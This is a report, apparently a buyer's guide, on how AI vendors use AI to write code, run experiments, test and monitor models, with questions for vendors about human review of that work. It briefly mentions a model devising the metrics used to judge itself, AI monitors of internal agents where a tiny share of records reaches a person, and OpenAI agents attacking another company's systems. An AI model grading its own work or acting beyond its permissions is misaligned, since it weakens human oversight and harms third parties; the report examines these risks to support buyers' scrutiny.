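# Questions for AI vendors about their use of AI in model development, testing and release

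## How AI vendors use AI to build, test and release models

Companies that develop large AI models now use those models to help make the next ones. At some of these companies, an AI system writes most of the code, runs many of the experiments, prepares some of the data that new models learn from, and helps test those models. As recently as the start of 2025, people wrote nearly all the code at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. A business that buys AI relies on its supplier's tests and reviews, so it has reason to ask whether people or AI did that work.

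Two kinds of company sell AI. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral, trains the model itself. An application vendor sells a product that runs on another company's model, such as a contract-review tool that sends each contract to Claude and shows the lawyer the response. This report uses "AI vendor" for both where the difference does not matter. An application vendor can describe how its own engineers work and how it tests its own product, but it usually knows only what the developer discloses about the underlying model's training. It may well use AI for its own programming. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

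### From data to updates

To build a commercial model, the developer first collects text, code and images, cleans them, and adds examples made for training, such as questions paired with good answers. AI now does some of this work. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, and Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to an amended version of the filing, Claude increasingly generates and processes training data.

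Then engineers write the training code, the software that feeds data to the model and adjusts it. This step has changed the most. *When AI builds itself*, a paper Anthropic published in June 2026, describes engineers who set the goal and review the result while Claude works out the method. In one example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the machines, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that the job would normally have taken two to three days.

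OpenAI used stronger language in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), calling the model its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the training run, manage the deployment and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software firms already use AI for similar tasks. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, is consistent with that criticism, as it places the model below OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

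Researchers also run experiments, trying out ideas at small scale and keeping what works. AI has become very good at experiments where the goal is to improve a measured score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small model, and Claude must make it run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left.

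More open-ended research still depends on people. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, a team of Claude agents (models that work through a task in many steps, running programs as they go) closed 97% of the performance gap in a research problem on which two people had closed 23% in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

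A vendor may use a new model to help evaluate that same model. During early testing of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, an OpenAI researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn. The model devised simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased user replies, and progress on the task. It then ran them over all the session logs and wrote the report. The conclusion was that users were happier with the new model. That may well be right, but the model had designed the measures used to evaluate it.

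Safety testing checks, for example, whether a model would help someone break into a computer system or take harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic's filing lists automated safety audits among the tasks in which Claude takes part. AI also monitors the agents that do the development work. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging* that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checks every action before it happens. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two records in a thousand. If both figures cover the same set of records, a person sees roughly one record in every one to two million through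 this review.

People still make the release decision. OpenAI writes that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and when it sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. But the people who decide must rely on test results and summaries, and AI increasingly helps produce both.

Vendors also use AI to update their services after release. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to find bugs that were affecting users and to adjust computing capacity as traffic surged. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes to Anthropic's API, the connection through which customers' software calls the model. The fixes cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the work. Such updates change the service customers use, but the model's name can stay the same.

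### What the developers' figures count

Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves, and each company counts something different.

| Developer and date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% of code | lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | over 90% of code | "contributions" to the codebase | Business Standard |
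| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% of AI research and development | work that Claude "leads" while a person supervises | Mint |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | running time of agents in the research organisation, in eight-hour days | OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% of new code | code that AI generated and engineers approved | EconoTimes |

The rise from 80% to 90% in the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude may be due as much to how the code is counted as to Claude writing more of it. In June, the company's leaders already put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code were included; the 80% figure covered only production code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the share-listing prospectus does not define "contribution". The prospectus also does not disclose how much of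 the code goes live without human edits. In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity, because a long program can do little and AI makes it easy to produce more code. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this "almost certainly" overstated the real gain. For the third quarter, it reported a multiple of 45 for the average volume of code per engineer. The estimated increase in the pace of model improvement was much smaller. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was allowed to examine Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3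 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced on September 17, 2026. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude's share at AL4 was below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is now at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports Anthropic's cautions that laboratories share no standard method and that AI systems may be poor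 judges of work that AI produced.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure is also easy to misread. It measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, not how many researchers those agents could replace. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October 2026 that his own 75% figure had become "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

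Comparable figures from Meta, xAI and Mistral are hard to find, so a buyer whose product runs on one of their models will probably have to ask for them. In March 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and claimed that the model had handled a large share of its own training research. Tom's Hardware noted that the benchmarks behind the claim were internal and nobody had replicated them.

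Anthropic sells a coding agent, so a prospectus describing Claude as doing nearly all of the company's engineering also advertises its product. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw in the June paper "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". There is little doubt about the direction of the trend, since rival companies describe the same thing and METR's outside review is consistent with it, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

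### How this could reach a customer

AI-generated development work is the code, tests, training data, experiments, analyses and release documents that an AI system produces for the vendor. If nobody reads this work, a fault in it could be enough to harm, for example, a company that runs its payroll on a tool built with one of the vendor's models. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Some of the extra code surely needs no close reading, but the rest must either wait for review or go partly unread.

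Tests can miss an error if they rely on the same mistaken assumption as the code. Suppose a payroll tool should round overtime up to the next quarter-hour, but the model that writes the code takes this to mean the nearest quarter-hour. An engineer then asks the same model for tests. It writes tests that expect the nearest quarter-hour, and they all pass. The same problem can arise at a larger scale when a developer uses one model to grade another.

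The pace of development is also a problem for buyers. If a buyer needs four months to assess a model and its supplier replaces models every three, each model will be replaced before the assessment is finished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that governance frameworks and evaluation methods are struggling to keep up. Faster progress could also lead to bigger changes in each release instead of more frequent releases, which would be no easier for the buyer.

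The developers' figures measure volume and give little indication of how often such faults occur, and there is a decent case that AI makes the code safer. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its codebase, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its consumer service, before they reached production. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* covers an interview in which Pichai said that Google's engineers submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse a third fewer in the four weeks after the company launched its Argon model.

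Neither result is conclusive. Anthropic tested its own tool on its own past incidents, the tool would have missed about two thirds of those bugs, and such a test cannot show what new faults AI-written code introduces. Google's result covers only four weeks, the cause of the drop is uncertain, and engineers reverse a change only when somebody has noticed a fault. Still, a buyer would be wrong to mark a vendor down merely for using AI, because a vendor that refused to let AI check its code might well ship more bugs. The buyer needs to learn whether anybody controls how the vendor uses AI.

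### The four subjects of questioning, and what an answer is worth

Faults can go unnoticed when nobody reads the work, which is a reason to ask vendors about human review. Human review here means that a named person examines a piece of work and has the time, knowledge and authority to reject it. An engineer who clicks "approve" on a change too long to read has not reviewed it in this sense.

To guard against shared blind spots, the buyer should ask about the independence of the vendor's evaluation tools (the test sets, test code, graders and monitors used to judge a model) and of the people who run them. Independence is a matter of degree and depends on how separate the evaluators' errors and interests are from those of the model and company they judge.

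The pace of development makes two kinds of condition relevant, both fixed in advance. A renewed-review trigger requires a vendor or a buyer to repeat an assessment, and a change of the underlying model is an obvious candidate. A release threshold requires the vendor to delay, restrict or stop a release or a training run. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents had attacked another company's systems.

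A vendor can give a fluent answer on any of these subjects, so the buyer has to decide how far to rely on it. Assurance is evidence, from the vendor or an outsider, that gives the buyer grounds to rely on a claim, and it can be strong or weak. METR's review of Anthropic counts as assurance because an outside body saw internal data and reached its own conclusions. But Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so METR warned that readers must trust its judgement more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster.

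Assurance theatre means policies, certificates or answers that look like control but do not change what the vendor does. For example, a vendor's policy might require a person to approve every AI-written change. The vendor might have every approval on file, even though one engineer gave sixty of them in one morning and the team has not rejected a change in a year. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The policy may have worked well when the team wrote it and had five changes a day to read.

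## Deciding what to ask, whom to ask and what is already published

To find out whether sixty approvals in one morning followed real reviews, a buyer has to ask for records, read them and probably argue about them. Most purchases don't justify that much work, so the buyer first has to pick out the ones that do.

### Sorting purchases by the cost of a hidden fault

The buyer should start by listing the AI applications its staff already use, because it may not know about some of them. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users rather than central purchasing.

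For each use, the buyer can then estimate how much harm a fault in the AI could do if nobody noticed it for several months. The harm from a meeting-summary tool would be small, because the people who attended can spot a wrong summary and little depends on it. It would be greater for payroll, where an error can repeat every month for thousands of people, though the company can pay back what it owes. A tool that checks contracts might miss a liability clause, and the company might not find out until a dispute three years later.

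Faults can stay hidden for a long time when each result looks reasonable on its own. An Observer article on AI procurement gives the example of Workday's software for screening job applicants, and states as fact that the software broke US age-discrimination law by favouring people under 40. Applicants allege this in a lawsuit, and Workday denies it. If the allegation is right, no employer could have seen the pattern in a single rejection.

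The buyer should decide how much to ask about each use of a product separately. The same assistant might draft emails in one department and approve invoices in another, and only the second use needs close questioning. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software*, a list of questions for buyers, recommends fitting the evaluation to the work that the AI does. It asks, for example, which financial transactions an agent can execute without human review. If the full set of questions takes two people three weeks, that is a reasonable amount of time to spend on payroll but far too much for meeting notes.

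### Why not just test the product?

There is a good case for testing a vendor's product and ignoring how it was made. A trial on the buyer's own payslips or contracts produces evidence that the buyer controls, rather than an answer that the vendor wrote. A vendor with excellent procedures can still sell a poor product, and its own tests may not fit the buyer's work. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) points out that a model that passed safety tests as a consumer chatbot may be unsuitable for healthcare decisions.

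This argument works well for frequent faults. Suppose a payroll tool gets one payslip in 50 wrong. A trial of 500 payslips would contain about ten errors, and a careful checker would almost certainly find some. If the tool instead gets one payslip in 10,000 wrong, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of containing an error. The buyer would need to check about 30,000 payslips to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Yet a company that pays 5,000 people monthly issues 60,000 payslips a year and should expect about six wrong ones. That many errors is tolerable in payslips but not in decisions to refuse insurance claims for cancer treatment.

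Real faults are also less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. Any trial held in June, however large, will miss a fault that appears only when someone changes tax status in the last week of the year.

A trial also doesn't cover changes made after it, though most of them are presumably improvements. For example, a buyer who tested Anthropic's API in March 2026 did not test the hundreds of fixes that Claude made to it in April.

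The vendor is better placed than the buyer to find rare faults. If a vendor handles a million requests of one kind a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 occurs about 100 times a day. The buyer cannot see those cases, but it can ask whether anyone at the vendor looks for them and who checks the next version before release. So buyers should test every product they care about and, for high-stakes uses, also ask about the vendor's process.

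### Which company can answer

Most companies buy AI products rather than build them. Tully and colleagues estimate that 76% of companies' AI uses in 2025 were bought. When the seller is an application vendor, at least two companies do the development work, and each can answer questions only about its own part.

| Subject | What the application vendor can answer for | What the model developer can answer for |
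|---|---|---|
| Human review | Changes to the product's code and to the instructions it sends the model | Changes to training code, training data and the model service |
| Evaluation tools | Tests of the whole product on the customer's kind of task | Tests of the model's abilities and safety |
| Renewed review | What it rechecks when the underlying model changes | What counts as a new version, and how much notice customers get |
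| Release thresholds | When it would hold back a product update or stay on an older model | When it would delay or restrict a model, or stop a training run |

There may be more companies in the chain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards, distinguishes five roles in its AI Controls Matrix (described in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026). Besides the model provider, the application provider and the customer, it lists the cloud company that hosts the system and the "orchestrated service provider", which supplies the layer that connects models to data and other software. If a contract-review tool reaches Claude through a cloud company's platform, for instance, the cloud company decides when to remove an old version from that platform.

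A product may also use several models, perhaps a cheap one for routine requests and a stronger one for hard cases. Many buyers also have several suppliers. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 81% of enterprises had three or more model families in testing or production. A buyer needs answers to the questions for developers for each model that affects a high-stakes use.

An application vendor that says "we use Claude, and Anthropic takes safety very seriously" has said nothing about its own work and very little about Anthropic's. It should at least give the customer the name and exact version of every model in the product, and say whether a model can change without the vendor doing anything. It should also forward the developer's notices of changes and withdrawals, and any documentation about the model's limits that it is allowed to share. The National Law Review article says that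 a customer may be unable to inspect a vendor's subcontractors directly, but that the vendor should supply enough information to judge them. If the customer asks how the developer reviews its training code and the vendor doesn't know, the vendor should say so rather than guess.

### Reading before asking

Large developers publish a good deal, and a question that a public document already answers wastes the vendor's patience.

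The system card is the natural place to start, since it reports the developer's tests. But cards rarely include how much of the test code AI wrote or how many changes to the training code a person read. They also don't cover what an application vendor has built on top of the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. A developer of the largest models must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include all of this in its system card, so a buyer may not find a separate report.

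The same large developers must publish a safety framework that explains which risks they measure and what they do when those risks reach a stated level. The most relevant requirement for a buyer interested in AI-generated development work is that the framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But developers send the summaries of those internal assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. "Catastrophic" also means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so the requirement does not cover smaller harms such as payroll errors.

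SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can enforce it, so a misled customer cannot sue under it. Developers may redact trade secrets. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so a buyer should check that SB 53 is still in force before relying on it.

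Some developers go further and publish risk reports, which assess the danger from their models as a group. According to an article on the trading site Webull, Anthropic disclosed in one such report that people had used its models without the required safeguards against biological risks. It added that it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. Such a disclosure counts somewhat in a vendor's favour, since it means somebody looked for failures and the company published one. But these reports concern the gravest risks, so a buyer will learn little from them about everyday reliability.

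A trust portal is a web page where a vendor keeps security certificates, summaries of penetration tests and privacy policies, some of which are available only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Application vendors often have one even when they publish nothing else. The portal can answer most questions about data storage and access. It rarely covers who reviews AI-written code, but if it includes a secure-development policy, that is a good place to look.

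In the European Union, companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a legal right to information about it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's provider to give them documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable-use policy
- its architecture and number of parameters
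- how to integrate it into other software
- where applicable, the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it

The entry on provenance may show that AI generated some of the data. The annex does not require the provider to disclose whether AI wrote the training code or the tests. The provider gives regulators more detailed documents about training and testing on request.

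The application vendor has this right and its customers do not, though a buyer that builds its own tool on a model can qualify. Everyone else has to ask the application vendor, which may have to keep parts of the information confidential. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026, so this part of the law is only now becoming enforceable.

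### What a prospectus adds

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus, and it has stronger legal reasons to be accurate there than in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over a materially false statement or misleading omission without proving that it meant to deceive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

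The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing covers the use of AI to build AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that its models could pass on flaws to later models, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also says that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and it does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

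Customers can learn little from such warnings about how likely a harm is or what Anthropic does to prevent it. Companies list every risk they can think of because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over, and Jay Ritter, a University of Florida expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. A statement that something "could" happen is also very hard to prove false. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for saying little about the risks to everyone else. Liability for the filing is likewise owed to investors, so it gives no claim to a customer with a faulty product.

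Still, the prospectus gives the buyer a good opening question: "You told investors that inherited flaws could be hard to detect. What do you do to detect them?" A vendor can't easily call that far-fetched. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds much of the document to be boilerplate but reads AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. Anthropic says it needs this to keep up with its rivals, so no customer is going to persuade it to stop.

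Listed companies must keep filing quarterly and annual reports, so the buyer can check them for changes to the warnings. A private developer has no prospectus to read.

### What existing question lists leave out

Buyers can start from the lists of questions that several organisations publish. These lists mostly cover the AI being sold and leave out the vendor's use of AI to make it.

The largest of these question sets is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It has 320 questions tied to 247 controls, and vendors are asked to justify their answers with evidence. The Alliance says it covers governance, security, privacy and operational resilience, and sorts the controls by stage of the AI lifecycle, including development. A question about AI-generated development work would fit there, but the Alliance does not mention one in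 its description. A buyer who adopts the questionnaire should check for such a question and add it if it is missing.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* is for public bodies and suits custom projects better than off-the-shelf products. Most of its questions are for buyers to ask themselves, such as whether AI is the right tool at all. It asks about human oversight of important decisions that use the AI's output, but not about the vendor's use of AI in its own development work.

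Lawyers' lists have the same gap. Juneau (2026), in *10 Questions Every Organization Should Ask a Potential AI Vendor*, warns against adopting AI without understanding how the developer made the model. Her questions about how it was made cover the source and quality of the training data and the developer's right to use it. Her question on human oversight is again about outputs. The National Law Review article comes closer by asking how the vendor tests models before deployment and whether secure-development practices extend to model development. Its definition of human-in-the-loop controls also includes human review of training data, but the article does not ask whether AI wrote or tested any of the work.

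This is understandable, since the lists grew out of software security and data protection, and AI wrote little production code until recently. The gap is also easy to fill. TechTarget's list includes questions about what permissions an agent needs and which actions require human approval. A buyer can ask the vendor the same questions about the agents that write the vendor's code. Adding a few such questions to a list that vendors already know will probably get better answers than sending them an unfamiliar form.

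### How much a buyer can demand

The buyer may get no answers. The Observer article argues that a few dominant providers can set terms and change them without negotiating, that most procurement teams lack the expertise to examine AI systems, and that executives press them to buy quickly. As evidence of the providers' power, it states, without naming a source, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 88% of enterprise use of large language models.

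The number matches the Menlo Ventures report of December 2025, which gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, and its report marks the company as an investment. Dataconomy reports that Menlo led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined another. The shares are estimates of spending on models through their APIs, based on a survey of 495 US decision-makers. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and compared them with published financial results. The shares do not describe enterprise use worldwide, and they are now about a year old.

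Other counts differ considerably. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), based on about 150 respondents, had the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, which makes 77%. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, counted use among its own customers in September 2025 and found OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3%. That makes about 76%. So the sources disagree badly about who leads, which is where Menlo's stake in Anthropic matters most, but all of them give three companies at least three quarters of the market. The Observer's argument survives with a less exact number. (The author's employer, Trilateral Research, advises companies on adopting AI, so it too has an interest in persuading buyers that procurement is hard.)

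Buyers lack leverage mainly with model developers. An ordinary customer is unlikely to get OpenAI to describe its code review in writing, and should save its few direct questions for what the published documents don't cover. Application vendors face more competition. Tully and colleagues estimate that startups took 63% of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier, and a startup that wants a bank as a customer has good reason to answer the bank's questions. The startup may also buy enough from the developer to get a reply that the bank could not.

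## Asking about human review of AI-generated work

A startup that wants a bank's business will probably answer seven questions about who reads its AI-generated work. The bank should ask for a record with each answer, because a careful vendor and a careless one can have the same written policy. Most of the questions concern code, which engineers submit as separate changes. Merging a change adds it to the shared code that the vendor uses to build its product.

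| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI-generated work must a person read before you merge or use it? | "We keep a human in the loop." | A written list of the systems and kinds of change that need a reader, and of those that don't | The setting that blocks a merge without approval, and a month's log of who read what |
| Who may approve it? | "Our engineers." | People who know that part of the code, and never the person who prompted the AI | The list of approvers, and a sample of approvals to compare with it |
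| How long do reviewers spend? | "As long as they need." | Reviewing hours available, lines submitted, and how many approvals came within two minutes | Timestamps and change sizes for one month |
| How often do they reject work? | "Our quality is very high." | The share they send back, and the usual reasons | Ten rejected changes with the reviewers' comments |
| What do you sample or leave to AI reviewers? | "AI checks everything." | Which changes no person reads, and what people find in a random sample of them | The sampling log, including the faults |
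| Do test code, training data and safety analyses get the same review? | "We review all production code." | A separate rule for each, with a named owner | One recent review record of each kind |
| Who answers for a missed fault? | "We take full responsibility." | A named manager who can slow the work down | The last incident report, with the review history of the faulty change |

Code-hosting systems such as GitHub log who approved each change and when, so a vendor can produce several of these records in an afternoon. The vendor may reasonably refuse to hand over its code, but it can share the records with names and trade secrets removed, or show the log on a shared screen.

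### How review thinned at one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes each of them merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months. By then it was producing about three times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only one and a half times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

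The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of all changes at the start and 21% at the end, while approvals without any comment stayed near 50%. Silent approvals therefore rose from just over half of human reviews to more than two thirds. At either date, the company could truthfully have told a customer that people reviewed most of its code.

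An approval without comments isn't necessarily careless, since a good small change may not need any. Reviewers also don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written changes. After adjusting for size, these changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. The volume of work is a likelier cause of the thinner human review.

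It is also unclear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed, and the changes labelled as AI-written may have been mostly the safer ones. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI tools and many new projects.

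Human review has also declined in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined changes from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, though that gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. For the 42 busiest accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, the rate was much lower and dropped below 30%. A company-wide average can hide accounts like these, so the buyer should ask separately for the review rate of the vendor's busiest automated accounts.

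Surveys by companies that sell a remedy for the problem they report are much weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a New Relic survey finding that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as human-written code that a colleague has reviewed. New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, and its survey also found almost unanimous support for such monitoring. The article gives no sample size. The finding may be right, but a buyer should not quote it to a vendor.

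### Who must read it, and who may approve

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had several outages, and the Financial Times reported that the company was tightening its review of AI-assisted work. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the reported plan would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes both that denial and internal documents, reported by CNBC, in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

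An outsider can't tell whether Amazon adopted the rule, dropped it or only discussed it. A buyer can avoid this uncertainty by asking its vendor to show the setting that blocks unapproved merges.

Amazon's account also points to a gap in such rules. The company says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI at all. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so a rule about AI-written code would not have applied. For systems whose failure customers would notice, the vendor's rule should also cover actions engineers take on an AI's advice.

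Senior approval is most useful when the person submitting a change doesn't know the code well, which AI makes more likely. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 67.5% of the changes people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they changed. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted changes from core members. For changes made without AI, the pattern was reversed. The AI-assisted changes from outsiders may have been easier, but a buyer should still ask whether approvers know the part of the code they approve. This can be difficult for a vendor to ensure because it has a limited number of such people, and their time is limited.

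### Whether the hours add up

A buyer can use four numbers from the vendor to check a claim that people read all the code it merges. Suppose the vendor merges 2,000 changes a day of 200 lines each, and 150 engineers each spend two hours a day on review. That gives them 300 hours in total, or 9 minutes per change. To read all 400,000 lines, they would have to read about 1,300 lines an hour. If careful reading goes at 400 lines an hour, they could read only 120,000 lines, or 30% of the code. Reading all of it at that speed would take 500 engineers, each reviewing for two hours a day.

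The figure of 400 lines an hour is an assumption, and the vendor should replace it with a rate measured on its own staff. As a rough comparison, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) gave practitioners up to ten minutes to review files of about 77 lines. Someone who used all ten minutes would have reviewed about 460 lines an hour, but the study set that limit and did not measure how fast people can read carefully. Even at 800 lines an hour, the engineers in the example could read only 60% of the code.

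The size of the changes can matter more than the reading speed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. If the 2,000 changes in the example averaged 66 lines, the same engineers could read 91% of the code. But a few very large changes can pull the average far above the median, so the buyer should ask for the total number of lines per day rather than the size of a typical change.

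Spending enough time on a review doesn't guarantee careful reading. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers treat as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. Review times are therefore most useful for exposing reviews that were impossibly fast, such as 600 lines in two minutes. An engineer who spent an hour on those lines may still have read them poorly.

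Rejection rates are even harder to interpret. At the company in the doubling study, the share of changes that engineers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, but this may not reflect stricter review, because the share with a human comment nearly halved over the same period. A low rejection rate might mean that reviewers approve changes without checking them properly, or that engineers fix their work before they submit it. If a vendor sets its reviewers a target for rejections, they can meet it by rejecting changes for trivial reasons. A buyer will therefore learn more from ten rejected changes and the reasons for them than from the rejection rate.

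### What an AI reviewer can take over

A vendor that can't read all its code will probably give much of the review to an AI, which can read every change before it merges. There is reasonable evidence that this helps. In a retrospective test at Anthropic, automated review caught about a third of the bugs that had slipped past engineers and caused incidents. This is a good reason to add an AI reviewer to the human ones, but it doesn't justify removing the people, because Anthropic has not reported how many of the bugs caught by human reviewers the tool would miss.

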